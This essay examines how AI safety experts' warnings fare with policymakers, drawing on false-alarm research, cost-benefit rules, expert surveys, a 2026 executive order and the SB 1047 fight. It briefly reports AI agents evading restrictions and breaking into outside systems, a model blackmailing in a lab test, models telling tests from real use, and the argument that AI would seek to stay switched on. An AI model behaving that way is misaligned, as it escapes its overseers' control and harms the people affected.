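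For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned households soon after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010 to find out what people had actually done. They interviewed 804 people, most of them in counties where a tornado had just struck. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios had done less to protect themselves. On these estimates, a ratio ten percentage points higher cuts the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing by about 39%. The researchers thought this was the first direct evidence that false alarm ratios affect behaviour, but they urged caution, and the response rate was only 11%.

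Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such loss of response among 4,162 adults surveyed in 12 southeastern states in the summer of 2016. The false alarm ratio in a person's county made no detectable difference to whether they had acted on a warning. When a warning proved false, people reported feeling relieved and grateful. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, although 44% said they would be more critical of it. These answers are weaker evidence than the comparison between counties, because it is easy to say you will listen next time.

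### Why the results conflict

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Lim and colleagues' standard errors suggest that a ratio ten points higher could have cut the odds of acting by at most about 6%, far less than the 18% in the earlier study.

The two studies differed in several ways, though. Trainor and colleagues reached people within about a month of a particular storm, whereas the later surveys relied on older memories. Mobile phone alerts had also become common between the two studies. The southeastern counties may also have been too similar to compare. Their average false alarm ratio was about 87%, and around 30% of respondents lived in counties where every recent warning had been false.

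People don't know how often warnings are wrong. The southeastern residents guessed that 39% of their tornado warnings were false alarms, less than half the true figure, and their guesses didn't correlate with their own county's record. In the telephone survey, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most of their areas had been false.

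This makes the simple version of the cry-wolf theory hard to believe, since people can't lose trust because of errors they haven't noticed. In the telephone survey, the actual false alarm ratio predicted behaviour, but people's impression of it did not. People may get into the habit of ignoring warnings without keeping count, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way. In the southeastern surveys, people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have taken action, possibly because people who take shelter every time have more unnecessary trips to remember.

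People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, but 35% described a warning issued without good cause. One person in the second group said of the forecasters, "they lied to us". People who think this way take a false alarm as evidence about forecasters' honesty as well as their skill. Respondents who trusted their local forecasters also thought false alarms were rarer, which suggests that trust affects how people see false alarms, as well as being affected by them.

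People can be forgiving even of a costly false alarm. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the wasted trip played only a minor part in their decisions about whether to leave again, according to research summarised on PreventionWeb by Dillon, who studies decisions about risk. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, notes that people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the last one was false, but that warnings of hazards with a high false alarm ratio become less effective over time.

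### Does giving a probability protect trust?

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems, because the experimenter decides how many alarms are false. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. People in such experiments tend to respond to alarms about as often as they expect them to be true. Someone who responded this way to a forecaster whose warnings are right one time in 12 would ignore 11 of every 12 correct warnings. People ignore far fewer alarms when they can check which ones are valid, but a congressional aide can rarely do that with a warning about AI.

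A forecaster might keep more trust by stating how likely the event is, because a mild night doesn't prove that "a 30% chance of frost" was wrong. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested this idea in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* with 354 students, who each decided whether to salt a town's roads on 60 simulated winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

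Most of the students got advice from a computer program on when to salt. The program recommended salting at a 10% chance of freezing for some students, and at 20%, 30% or 40% for others. These thresholds produced false alarm ratios from 68% down to 53%. Some students also saw the chance of freezing.

In a controlled experiment on weather warnings, students who received the most false alarms made worse decisions. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* quotes the researchers as calling this the first experimental evidence of a cry-wolf effect in weather decisions, though the effect was moderate. Reducing false alarms slightly, by issuing warnings at a 30% chance instead of 20%, made no significant difference to decisions or to how often students followed the advice. Showing students the probability improved both and raised average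 trust, though only from 2.49 to 2.74 on a six-point scale.

Research on tornado warnings has found similar results. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments in which people understood the danger better, and trusted the warning more, when it included a probability than when it only outlined the area at risk. Colours showing the level of risk confused some participants.

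An earlier version of the road-salting task had less encouraging results. Students who began with inaccurate forecasts trusted them less, even after they improved, than students who had seen accurate ones from the start (2.36 against 2.86 on a five-point scale). When the chance of freezing was low but still high enough to justify salting, students who saw the probability salted *less* often than those who saw only a predicted temperature. An AI safety expert who tells a senator that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe may therefore keep the senator's trust but fail to persuade him to act. The senator may also doubt the number, because an AI expert can't check probabilities against thousands of past cases as a weather forecaster can.

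### Near misses

*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) defines a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but did not, through luck. The danger was real, so a warning about it was justified. But according to an article published by AIHA, an association of workplace health and safety specialists, near misses look like false alarms to most people until something bad happens, and safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely treating them as warnings beforehand.

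Near misses can make people more complacent than if nothing had happened. People who learned that an earlier hurricane had narrowly spared them were less likely to take precautions against the next one. Newswise reports that this was true of professional risk experts as well as the general public, so experience may not protect officials from the same mistake. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that organisations and managers fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes and then feel safer.

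How people respond to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimate the danger and take more risks. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened has the opposite effect. Reminding people of the damage a near miss did can also prevent complacency.

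OpenAI's agents did little direct harm when they broke into outside computer systems in 2026. A safety researcher may think the world was lucky, while an official may conclude that companies catch such problems in time. Who is right depends on whether luck or a safeguard limited the damage, which can vary by incident. A company that discloses an incident and stresses how little harm resulted is accurate, but it also encourages the official's more comforting view.

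### From tornadoes to AI

A family that heeds a tornado warning loses perhaps half an hour in the basement, so it can put up with many false alarms. A legislator who acts on a warning about AI has to pass a law that costs money, angers companies and may stay in force for decades. She will probably tolerate fewer false alarms than the family would, although she also has more to fear from ignoring a warning that turns out to be right.

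Families seem to underestimate how many tornado warnings are false, partly because the Weather Service has no routine way of announcing that a warning was a false alarm or explaining why. In AI policy, critics publicize failed forecasts and count undated warnings among them, so officials and their aides could easily think the experts' record is worse than it is. An experiment like the one Schiff and Schiff ran on state legislators could measure the effect on trust by showing all of them the same AI warning and varying what they learn about the expert's past forecasts.

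American tornado warnings come from a single agency, which can decide to warn less often. AI warnings come from professors, chief executives, campaigners and people who have just resigned, and none of them can control the others. Suppose 20 experts each have a 10% chance of raising a false alarm in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A senator who thinks of "the AI safety people" as one source will therefore hear a false alarm almost every year, and one expert becoming more careful will hardly change that.

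Officials also get slower feedback on AI forecasts, which can take years to prove right or wrong. The students in the road-salting experiment learned each simulated night whether the advice had been right, and a tornado warning usually expires within an hour. With only a few AI results to go on, officials rely on what they already think of the expert. If they suspect she is protecting a donor or helping an AI company, they are more likely to treat a missed date as dishonesty than as bad luck, and the mistake will harm her more than it would harm someone they trust.

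Weather forecasters can also regain trust in a way that people who warn of extinction cannot. A tornado follows roughly one warning in four, and each time, people have a reason to take the next warning seriously. If AI did kill everyone, nobody would be left to credit the experts who warned of it. Their record on extinction can therefore contain only false alarms and predictions that are still open, however good their judgement is. Officials can instead judge them by their warnings about smaller events, some of which have come true, such as those about AI agents evading restrictions.

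## AI risk arguments and government standards of evidence

An official may trust an AI safety expert completely and still be unable to act on her advice. In the United States, a new regulation usually has to satisfy White House economists and then a judge, and neither will accept the official's trust in the expert as a justification. Much of what experts say about catastrophe isn't in a form that economists or judges can use. An official who asks for a cost estimate and gets an argument about superintelligence may start to doubt the expert's competence, even if he still believes she is honest.

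### What an American agency has to show

President Clinton set the basic test in a 1993 executive order. An agency must identify a compelling public need, such as a market failure, and then compare the costs and benefits of its options, including not regulating. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews major rules for the White House, still uses this test. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) extended it to independent agencies.

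President Trump has made the test harder to pass. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*, told agencies that benefits must still justify costs and that they must also find at least ten existing rules to eliminate for each new one. A national security rule is exempt from the second requirement only if the agency's cost-benefit analysis shows that security is the rule's main direct benefit and OMB's reviewers agree.

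OMB's Circular A-4 sets out how federal agencies should analyze the costs and benefits of regulations. The Biden administration rewrote it in 2023, but the Trump administration restored the 2003 version in early 2025 (Cordes, 2026, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*). That version tells agencies to focus on American citizens and residents and to report effects on foreigners separately. It also discounts future harms heavily. At its 7% rate, a $1 trillion loss in 30 years counts as about $131 billion today, compared with $552 billion at the 2% rate in the final 2023 version. An expert who thinks catastrophe is decades away therefore has a much weaker economic case than one who expects it soon.

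OMB's 2003 guidance also calls for a formal analysis of probabilities for rules that would affect the economy by more than $1 billion. OMB can send a rule back if the analysis isn't good enough. The most ambitious AI rules would therefore need probability estimates, which are the numbers experts find hardest to supply.

Officials don't apply these standards evenly. In *Regulatory Blind Spots*, Farber (2026) argues that agencies seem to overlook major benefits of the environmental and other rules they are now repealing. If he is right, an AI safety expert could produce an excellent economic analysis and still fail to persuade an official who ignores the benefits it identifies.

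### What a judge will ask

Companies can sue to overturn an agency's rule. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision about car safety, judges have required agencies to examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to their choice. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court threw out a rule on electing company directors because the Securities and Exchange Commission had assessed its economic effects poorly.

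Judges don't insist on certainty. In a 1980 case about benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, the Supreme Court's lead opinion required the workplace safety agency to show a "significant" risk before regulating. According to the opinion, a one-in-a-billion chance of death was clearly too small, but a reasonable person might well act on a chance of one in a thousand. Where scientists disagreed, the agency could lean towards caution as long as it had reputable scientific support. Most published estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe are well above one in a thousand, but a judge might not accept them as evidence.

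Congress doesn't have to meet these standards of evidence. It can pass an AI law because a speech alarmed enough members, and courts will usually ask only whether the law has a rational basis. Politicians apply the standards anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom called for empirical evidence when he vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, although no rule required him to.

### Britain's Green Book, and the language of spies

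Britain's Treasury has a similar manual, the Green Book. Officials who follow it explain why the government should intervene, draw up a long list of options, and compare the best of them with carrying on as before. British judges are generally less willing than American ones to question a government's economic analysis.

The Green Book's discount rate is 3.5%, which Cordes breaks down into 1.5% for people's preference for having things sooner and 2% because people in the future will probably be richer. The Treasury has traditionally attributed most of the 1.5% to the chance of an upheaval so severe that it wipes out a project's benefits. British officials planning a bridge have therefore assumed a yearly risk of about 1% that such an upheaval will make it worthless. Nobody derived this figure from the kind of evidence that critics demand of AI safety experts.

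Intelligence agencies have to describe threats that nobody can measure directly. ICD 203, a US directive on analytic standards, gives analysts fixed phrases for likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1% to 5%) and "very unlikely" (5% to 20%) up to "almost certain". Analysts must also state how confident they are, but not in the same sentence as the likelihood, because readers confuse the two.

AI safety experts could usefully copy Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US standard for intelligence analysis, in separating the likelihood of an event from confidence in the estimate. "I think the chance is about 10%. My confidence in that number is low" is more honest than "10%" alone. The directive's phrases for likelihood would serve these experts badly, though. An estimate of 5% falls on the boundary between "almost no chance" and "very unlikely", and either phrase could lead an official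 to disregard the risk. An estimate of 0.1% is below the bottom of the scale, which starts at 1%.

### What the experts can put in the file

Theory can explain how AI might cause harm. The best-known argument, instrumental convergence, holds that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on and acquire resources, because both help it achieve that goal. This explains how a harmless instruction could lead to trouble, but it provides no timeline or numerical estimate of the risk. An agency would also need evidence that real systems behave this way. The agents that evaded restrictions in 2026 provide some, although breaking a rule to finish a task is very different from trying to take over.

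Laboratory demonstrations are better at showing cause and effect, because researchers can change one detail and run the model again. But it is difficult to generalize from them to situations outside the laboratory. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, the researchers invented the company and the model's predicament, so an agency that relied on the result would have to say how often models face similar situations in real offices. Reassuring results may not predict how models behave once deployed, either. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

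Analogies are mostly useful for identifying policy options. In 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Comparisons like this suggest policies that governments already know how to run, such as inspections and licences. But policymakers can't use them to estimate how many deaths licensing AI would prevent, and opponents can choose a more favourable comparison, such as electricity.

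The economists cannot use any of these arguments to estimate how large the benefit of a rule would be. If they used experts' probability estimates, the estimated benefit would be enormous.

### $4.8 trillion

American agencies put a dollar value on reducing the risk of death. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million per statistical life, in 2025 dollars. The figure reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of any particular person. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

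If there is a 0.1% chance that AI kills all 340 million Americans, the expected number of deaths is 340,000. At $14.2 million per death, the expected loss is about $4.8 trillion, or roughly 15% of what the US economy produces in a year.

| Chance that AI kills all Americans | Expected deaths | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34 million | $483 trillion |
| 1% | 3.4 million | $48 trillion |
| 0.1% | 340,000 | $4.8 trillion |
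| 0.001% | 3,400 | $48 billion |
| One in a billion | 0.34 | $4.8 million |

An analyst will notice that every loss in this table is the probability multiplied by the same enormous constant. The population is known, and the value of a statistical life rests on decades of research. But the probability may be somebody's guess, and it determines whether the loss is smaller than the price of an office building or larger than the world economy. More precise figures for the other inputs can't reduce that uncertainty.

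The method also stops making sense for the largest risks in the table. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from what people pay to avoid small risks. For a 0.1% risk, the method implies that every American, including children, would pay $14,200 to avoid it, which many families would struggle to afford. For a 10% risk, it implies $1.42 million per person, which almost nobody has.

Other dangers can also have large estimated losses. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2014) shows that cost-benefit analysis fails when a society faces several possible catastrophes, because preventing each one can look worthwhile on its own even when preventing all of them does not. If separate analyses justified spending 10% of national income on each of 12 threats, a government that acted on all of them would have to spend 120%.

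The economist Martin Weitzman went further and argued that, under some assumptions about extreme outcomes, a society should pay almost any amount to avoid a tiny risk of destruction. Bailey's *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk* recounts William Nordhaus's objection that this theory implies spending $10 trillion to prevent a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike. The objection is a good reason to reject Weitzman's version, but it doesn't count for much against the simpler calculation, which values avoiding the same risk to Americans at about $48,000.

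A law's benefit also depends on how much of the risk it removes. A law that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth $480 billion, not the full $4.8 trillion. People who quote the full figure tend not to estimate this reduction, which requires a second guess about as hard as the first.

### Where the probabilities come from

The largest survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues. In late 2023 they surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The often-quoted claim that "over half" of researchers gave such an estimate uses the top of that range.

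Different groups of respondents saw different versions of the question:

| Cause of extinction, or of similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14% |

The second row is a reason to be wary of putting these answers into a formula. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the respondents' median estimate for it was higher, probably because the wording brought a vivid story to mind. Using the mean instead of the median would also triple the expected loss in the first row.

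Only about 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part in their survey. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 researchers, 2,500 see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If 25% of those worried researchers reply but only 12% of the others do, the survey gets 625 worried replies and 900 others. The response rate is about 15%, as in the actual survey, but the worried share appears to be 41% instead of 25%. Nobody knows whether the actual survey had this kind of bias. Grace and colleagues revealed little about the subject in their invitations, which should have reduced the problem.

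In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out what causes the disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics. The few AI safety researchers came mostly from a Cambridge fellowship on AI risk, so they are not a random sample even of their own field.

Field found that respondents fell into two clusters. One saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while the other expected it to act as an agent with drives of its own. The first cluster knew less about safety research. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Field concludes that explaining the basic concepts is a good place to start. It might be, but people who already fear AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so teaching the concepts might not change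 many minds.

His results also show how easily a single figure can mislead. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since those figures add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A senator who hears only one of the figures will get the wrong idea of what the experts think, and may feel cheated when he learns the other.

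### "Too unreliable to inform policy"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who examined the 2024 election deepfakes, think policymakers should ignore these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that the estimates rest on personal judgement. Insurers can use records of past car crashes, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but nobody has comparable laws for AI.

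A forecaster's track record doesn't help much with rare disasters either. Under a common scoring rule, the penalty for a forecast is the square of its error. If no catastrophe happens, a forecast of 1% gets a penalty of 0.0001 points and a forecast of 0.01% gets practically none, so the scores barely distinguish two forecasts that differ by a factor of 100.

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", chosen for accurate forecasts on ordinary questions, gave 0.38%. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

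Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest argument is probably their political one, that a government restricting what people may do owes them reasons they could accept without sharing a particular group's hunches.

One reply is that governments routinely act on judgement. Nobody can calculate the chance of a war from first principles, but intelligence agencies still estimate it and presidents still deploy warships. Leaving AI catastrophe out of an analysis because estimates of its probability are unreliable also has the same effect as setting the probability to zero, which is lower than almost any expert would put it.

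A better reply is that officials may not need the probability. Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, argues in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* against the view that missing information defeats the whole method. He recommends break-even analysis, which, as Sunstein puts it elsewhere, asks how high the benefits would have to be to justify the rule. For AI the calculation is short:

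break-even cut in yearly risk = yearly cost / (340 million × $14.2 million)

A law that costs $1 billion a year is worthwhile if it cuts the yearly chance of everyone dying by about one in 4.8 million, while one that costs $100 billion a year has to cut it by about one in 48,000.

The superforecasters' sceptical estimate of 0.38% comes to roughly one in 20,000 a year if the risk is spread evenly up to 2100. To meet these thresholds at that level of risk, the $1 billion law would have to remove only about 0.4% of the risk, but the $100 billion law would have to remove more than 40%. So even people who find the experts' estimates far too high have some reason to support cheap precautions, though not expensive ones.

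A cheap law passes a break-even test almost automatically, even though nobody can measure a 0.4% cut in AI risk and a bad law could increase the risk. Sunstein would let break-even analysis decide many cases in which regulators lack information. OMB's guidance treats it as one aid among several, which seems right here.

Other methods try to do without a single probability. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) suggests new wording for White House guidance that would let agencies use several such methods. Under robust decision making, officials test each policy against many possible futures and prefer one that has tolerable results in most. Under α-maxmin, they score each option by its worst and best cases, giving the worst case a weight of α. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Cost Benefit Analysis Deep Uncertainty* argues that agencies need such advice because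 OMB's 2003 guidance is vague and may have been out of date even then.

Using α-maxmin probably would not settle an argument about AI. Suppose the worst case is the $4.8 trillion loss, the best case is no loss, and a law costing $1 billion would halve any loss. The law is then worth passing if α is above about 0.0004. Opponents would say that α should be lower, so the parties would disagree about α instead of the probability. Robust decision making is more promising because it directs attention to measures that are useful whether or not the worst fears are right, such as better computer security.

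### Rules that produce evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a high standard of proof seems neutral but favours familiar, easily measured risks over new or diffuse ones. AI companies also hold much of the evidence and can choose what to publish. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by asking for more research, so an AI company that asks for more research may mainly want to delay regulation.

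Casper and colleagues want the first AI rules to help uncover evidence. They list 15 objectives for these rules, including registering models, reporting incidents, letting outsiders assess risks, and protecting whistleblowers.

Rishi Bommasani and 19 other researchers, including Narayanan, view evidence-based policy more favourably but make similar recommendations in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), published in *Science*. They call for testing before release, more disclosure by companies, monitoring of harms afterwards, and legal protection for independent researchers who probe AI systems. They also want officials to consider marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools. The trial that compared novices with and without AI in a virus laboratory is a good model because it measured marginal risk, though it was slow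 and inconclusive.

The two groups disagree more about what governments should do while they wait for evidence. The answer depends on whether the harm would arrive gradually or suddenly. Fake videos and lost jobs build up gradually, so officials can watch them and respond, and waiting a year does little harm. If the first serious loss of control over AI could be permanent, the decisive evidence would come too late to use. Someone who expects gradual harm will naturally think Casper and colleagues are making excuses for weak evidence, while someone who expects sudden harm will see little use in a monitoring programme that detects it only after it has happened.

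The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI abilities advance quickly while evidence about the risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, but those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The report doesn't recommend either course, which is appropriate for a scientific assessment but frustrating for ministers who have to choose.

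Companies have sometimes accepted a lower standard of evidence than governments. According to the same edition, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. An American agency that regulated on that basis would have trouble in court because it would not have shown that the danger was significant.

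Federal rules for gathering evidence also face an obstacle. Under Clark's guidance, any significant rule with a net cost counts towards the ten-for-one requirement, so an agency that wanted AI companies to report their test results might have to repeal ten other regulations before it could learn whether the results justified regulation. States don't have this requirement, which is one reason New York and California have got further with incident reporting.

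### What Mythos changed

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed a model called Mythos but kept it from general release because it could hack into computer systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and David Sacks were unlikely to take the company's word for this. Hegseth had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk weeks earlier, and Sacks had been accusing it of fear-mongering since the previous autumn. The episode is therefore a fair test of whether a demonstration can persuade officials who distrust the company giving it.

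Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of large financial companies to discuss what the model could do to their companies, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. By early May the White House was considering an executive order under which several agencies might test new models for safety. The trade publication CIO Dive called the new policy a "striking about-face" from Trump's repeal of Biden's order.

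The order that Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker than the early plans. A draft had allowed the government up to 90 days to review a model, which technology executives and some of Trump's advisers thought was too long. The White House abandoned a planned signing in May. The signed order set up a voluntary programme, and *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) puts the government's early access at 30 days.

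Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that the order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The National Security Agency makes the final decision, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Frazier and a co-author call the section on vetting models "conspicuously hands-off" in the legal publication Lawfare. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier* reports that Anthropic welcomed the order as "an important step".

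Mythos was one of several causes, and The Week's *AI* lists it first of three. Axios's *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cites a source who said a related plan was in the works before Mythos came out. Under that plan, the Pentagon would lead safety testing of AI that government bodies use. Still, no election or change of government explains the timing, and the meeting with the banks was plainly a response to the model. The demonstration probably turned a plan for the government's own software into a policy on frontier models in general.

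The result had three advantages that a warning about human extinction lacks. First, an engineer at a bank or a spy agency could confirm the software flaws without trusting Anthropic, its donors or its philosophy. Second, the likely victims were large financial companies with direct access to the Treasury secretary. Third, officials knew what to do about the danger, which was to find and fix the flaws before somebody else used them.

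The order also avoided most of the standards that a binding rule must meet. A voluntary programme imposes no compliance costs for economists to weigh and gives companies little to challenge in court. Mythos was enough evidence to justify a request, but no one had to establish whether it would also justify a regulation.

The experts did not regain their credibility either. In September, three months after signing the order, Trump called the fear of AI a hoax. He accepted that AI models can break into banks but still rejected the larger warning about extinction and the people who gave it. That position is less inconsistent than it sounds, because hacking ability is only one step in the argument that AI could cause extinction. But the experts had predicted that step and seem to have received very little credit for it.

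## The fight over California's SB 1047

In late August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that AI safety experts had helped to write. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. By then, opponents had said that the experts took a billionaire's money, belonged to an ideological movement, stood to profit from the bill, would entrench big companies and feared science-fiction scenarios. These attacks make the bill a good test of whether damage to experts' reputations can defeat a policy.

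### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

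SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure; and harm on the same scale from a model's actions that would be crimes if a person committed them. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

Developers of covered models had several duties:

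- Before training, they had to secure the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol.
- Before release, they had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable.
- Every year, they had to hire an outside auditor and send the state attorney general a signed statement of compliance.
- They had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

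The attorney general could sue a developer who broke these rules. If the violation hurt someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum fine would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill also protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for academics and start-ups.

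Wiener accepted many amendments on the way to this text.

| Provision | Earlier versions | Version that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Computing power alone | Computing power and a cost above $100 million |
| Safety standard | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Lying in safety documents | Perjury, a crime | Civil penalties |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | A nine-member board in an existing agency |
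| Fines | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Shutdown duty | Unclear for models already released | Only for models the developer controls |

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) calls the limit on enforcement before harm the most significant change to the bill, and notes that Anthropic asked for it. It slightly overstates the change by adding that the attorney general could no longer sue at all until harm was imminent, because the final text still let the attorney general seek a court order earlier. Anthropic complained about that power.

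### Who took which side

In Sacramento, a bill's "sponsors" are outside groups that help draft it and campaign for it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety; Encode Justice, a youth group now called Encode; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Hollywood actors' union also supported the bill. Elon Musk surprised many people by endorsing it two days before the Assembly vote.

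The bill's opponents included Google, Meta, OpenAI, the California Chamber of Commerce, the start-up investor Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI argued that the bill's focus on national security made it a matter for the federal government, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Three prominent scientists also opposed it: Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whom journalists call the "godmother of AI". On 15 August, eight California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed it the next day, calling it "well-intentioned but ill informed", Fortune (2024) reported.

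Anthropic changed its position over the summer. In June Dario Amodei said on a podcast that this kind of regulation was premature, according to Goldman's *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (2024). In July the company offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, and they adopted many but not all of its suggestions. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) stopped short of an endorsement, writing to Newsom that the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs but that it was "not certain of this". It also blamed the bill's supporters for some of the opposition, saying that they had underrated the danger of needless burdens "until very late in the process".

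### Money and effective altruism

Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, responded to a list of supporters linked to effective altruism by posting "EA just doing EA things". In August, Dean Ball, then a researcher at George Mason University, made a fuller case in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. He wrote that the Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy and had drafted the bill "in all but name". He also argued that almost everyone relevant outside the effective altruism community opposed it.

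The sum is about right. The claim about drafting is exaggerated, though the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, helped craft the bill. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Action Fund, said his group gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Economic Security California Action had no particular connection to effective altruism and mainly wanted the public computing cluster. Ball's claim that the supporters were isolated was wrong, at least about voters, as a poll he helped write showed a month later.

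Ball made a better point about the experts' influence when he wrote that legislators had turned to AI safety groups early on because "they were the only ones who showed up". In Washington, by contrast, senators had heard from more than 150 people with a wide range of views. Experts who advise legislators before anyone else can shape a bill, but people who get involved later may suspect they were deliberately shut out.

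### Dan Hendrycks's start-up

The most damaging personal charge concerned Hendrycks, who had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that makes tools for testing and protecting AI models. Gray Swan launched publicly in July 2024, while he was campaigning for SB 1047, which would require developers to test their models. The next day, the technology outlet Pirate Wires pointed out the connection and argued that Gray Swan could profit from the market the bill would create.

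Hendrycks replied that Gray Swan did not plan to offer the audits in the bill, which would check whether developers had followed their own protocols. The company said the same on 25 July and announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" (Gray Swan, 2024). He stayed on as an unpaid adviser.

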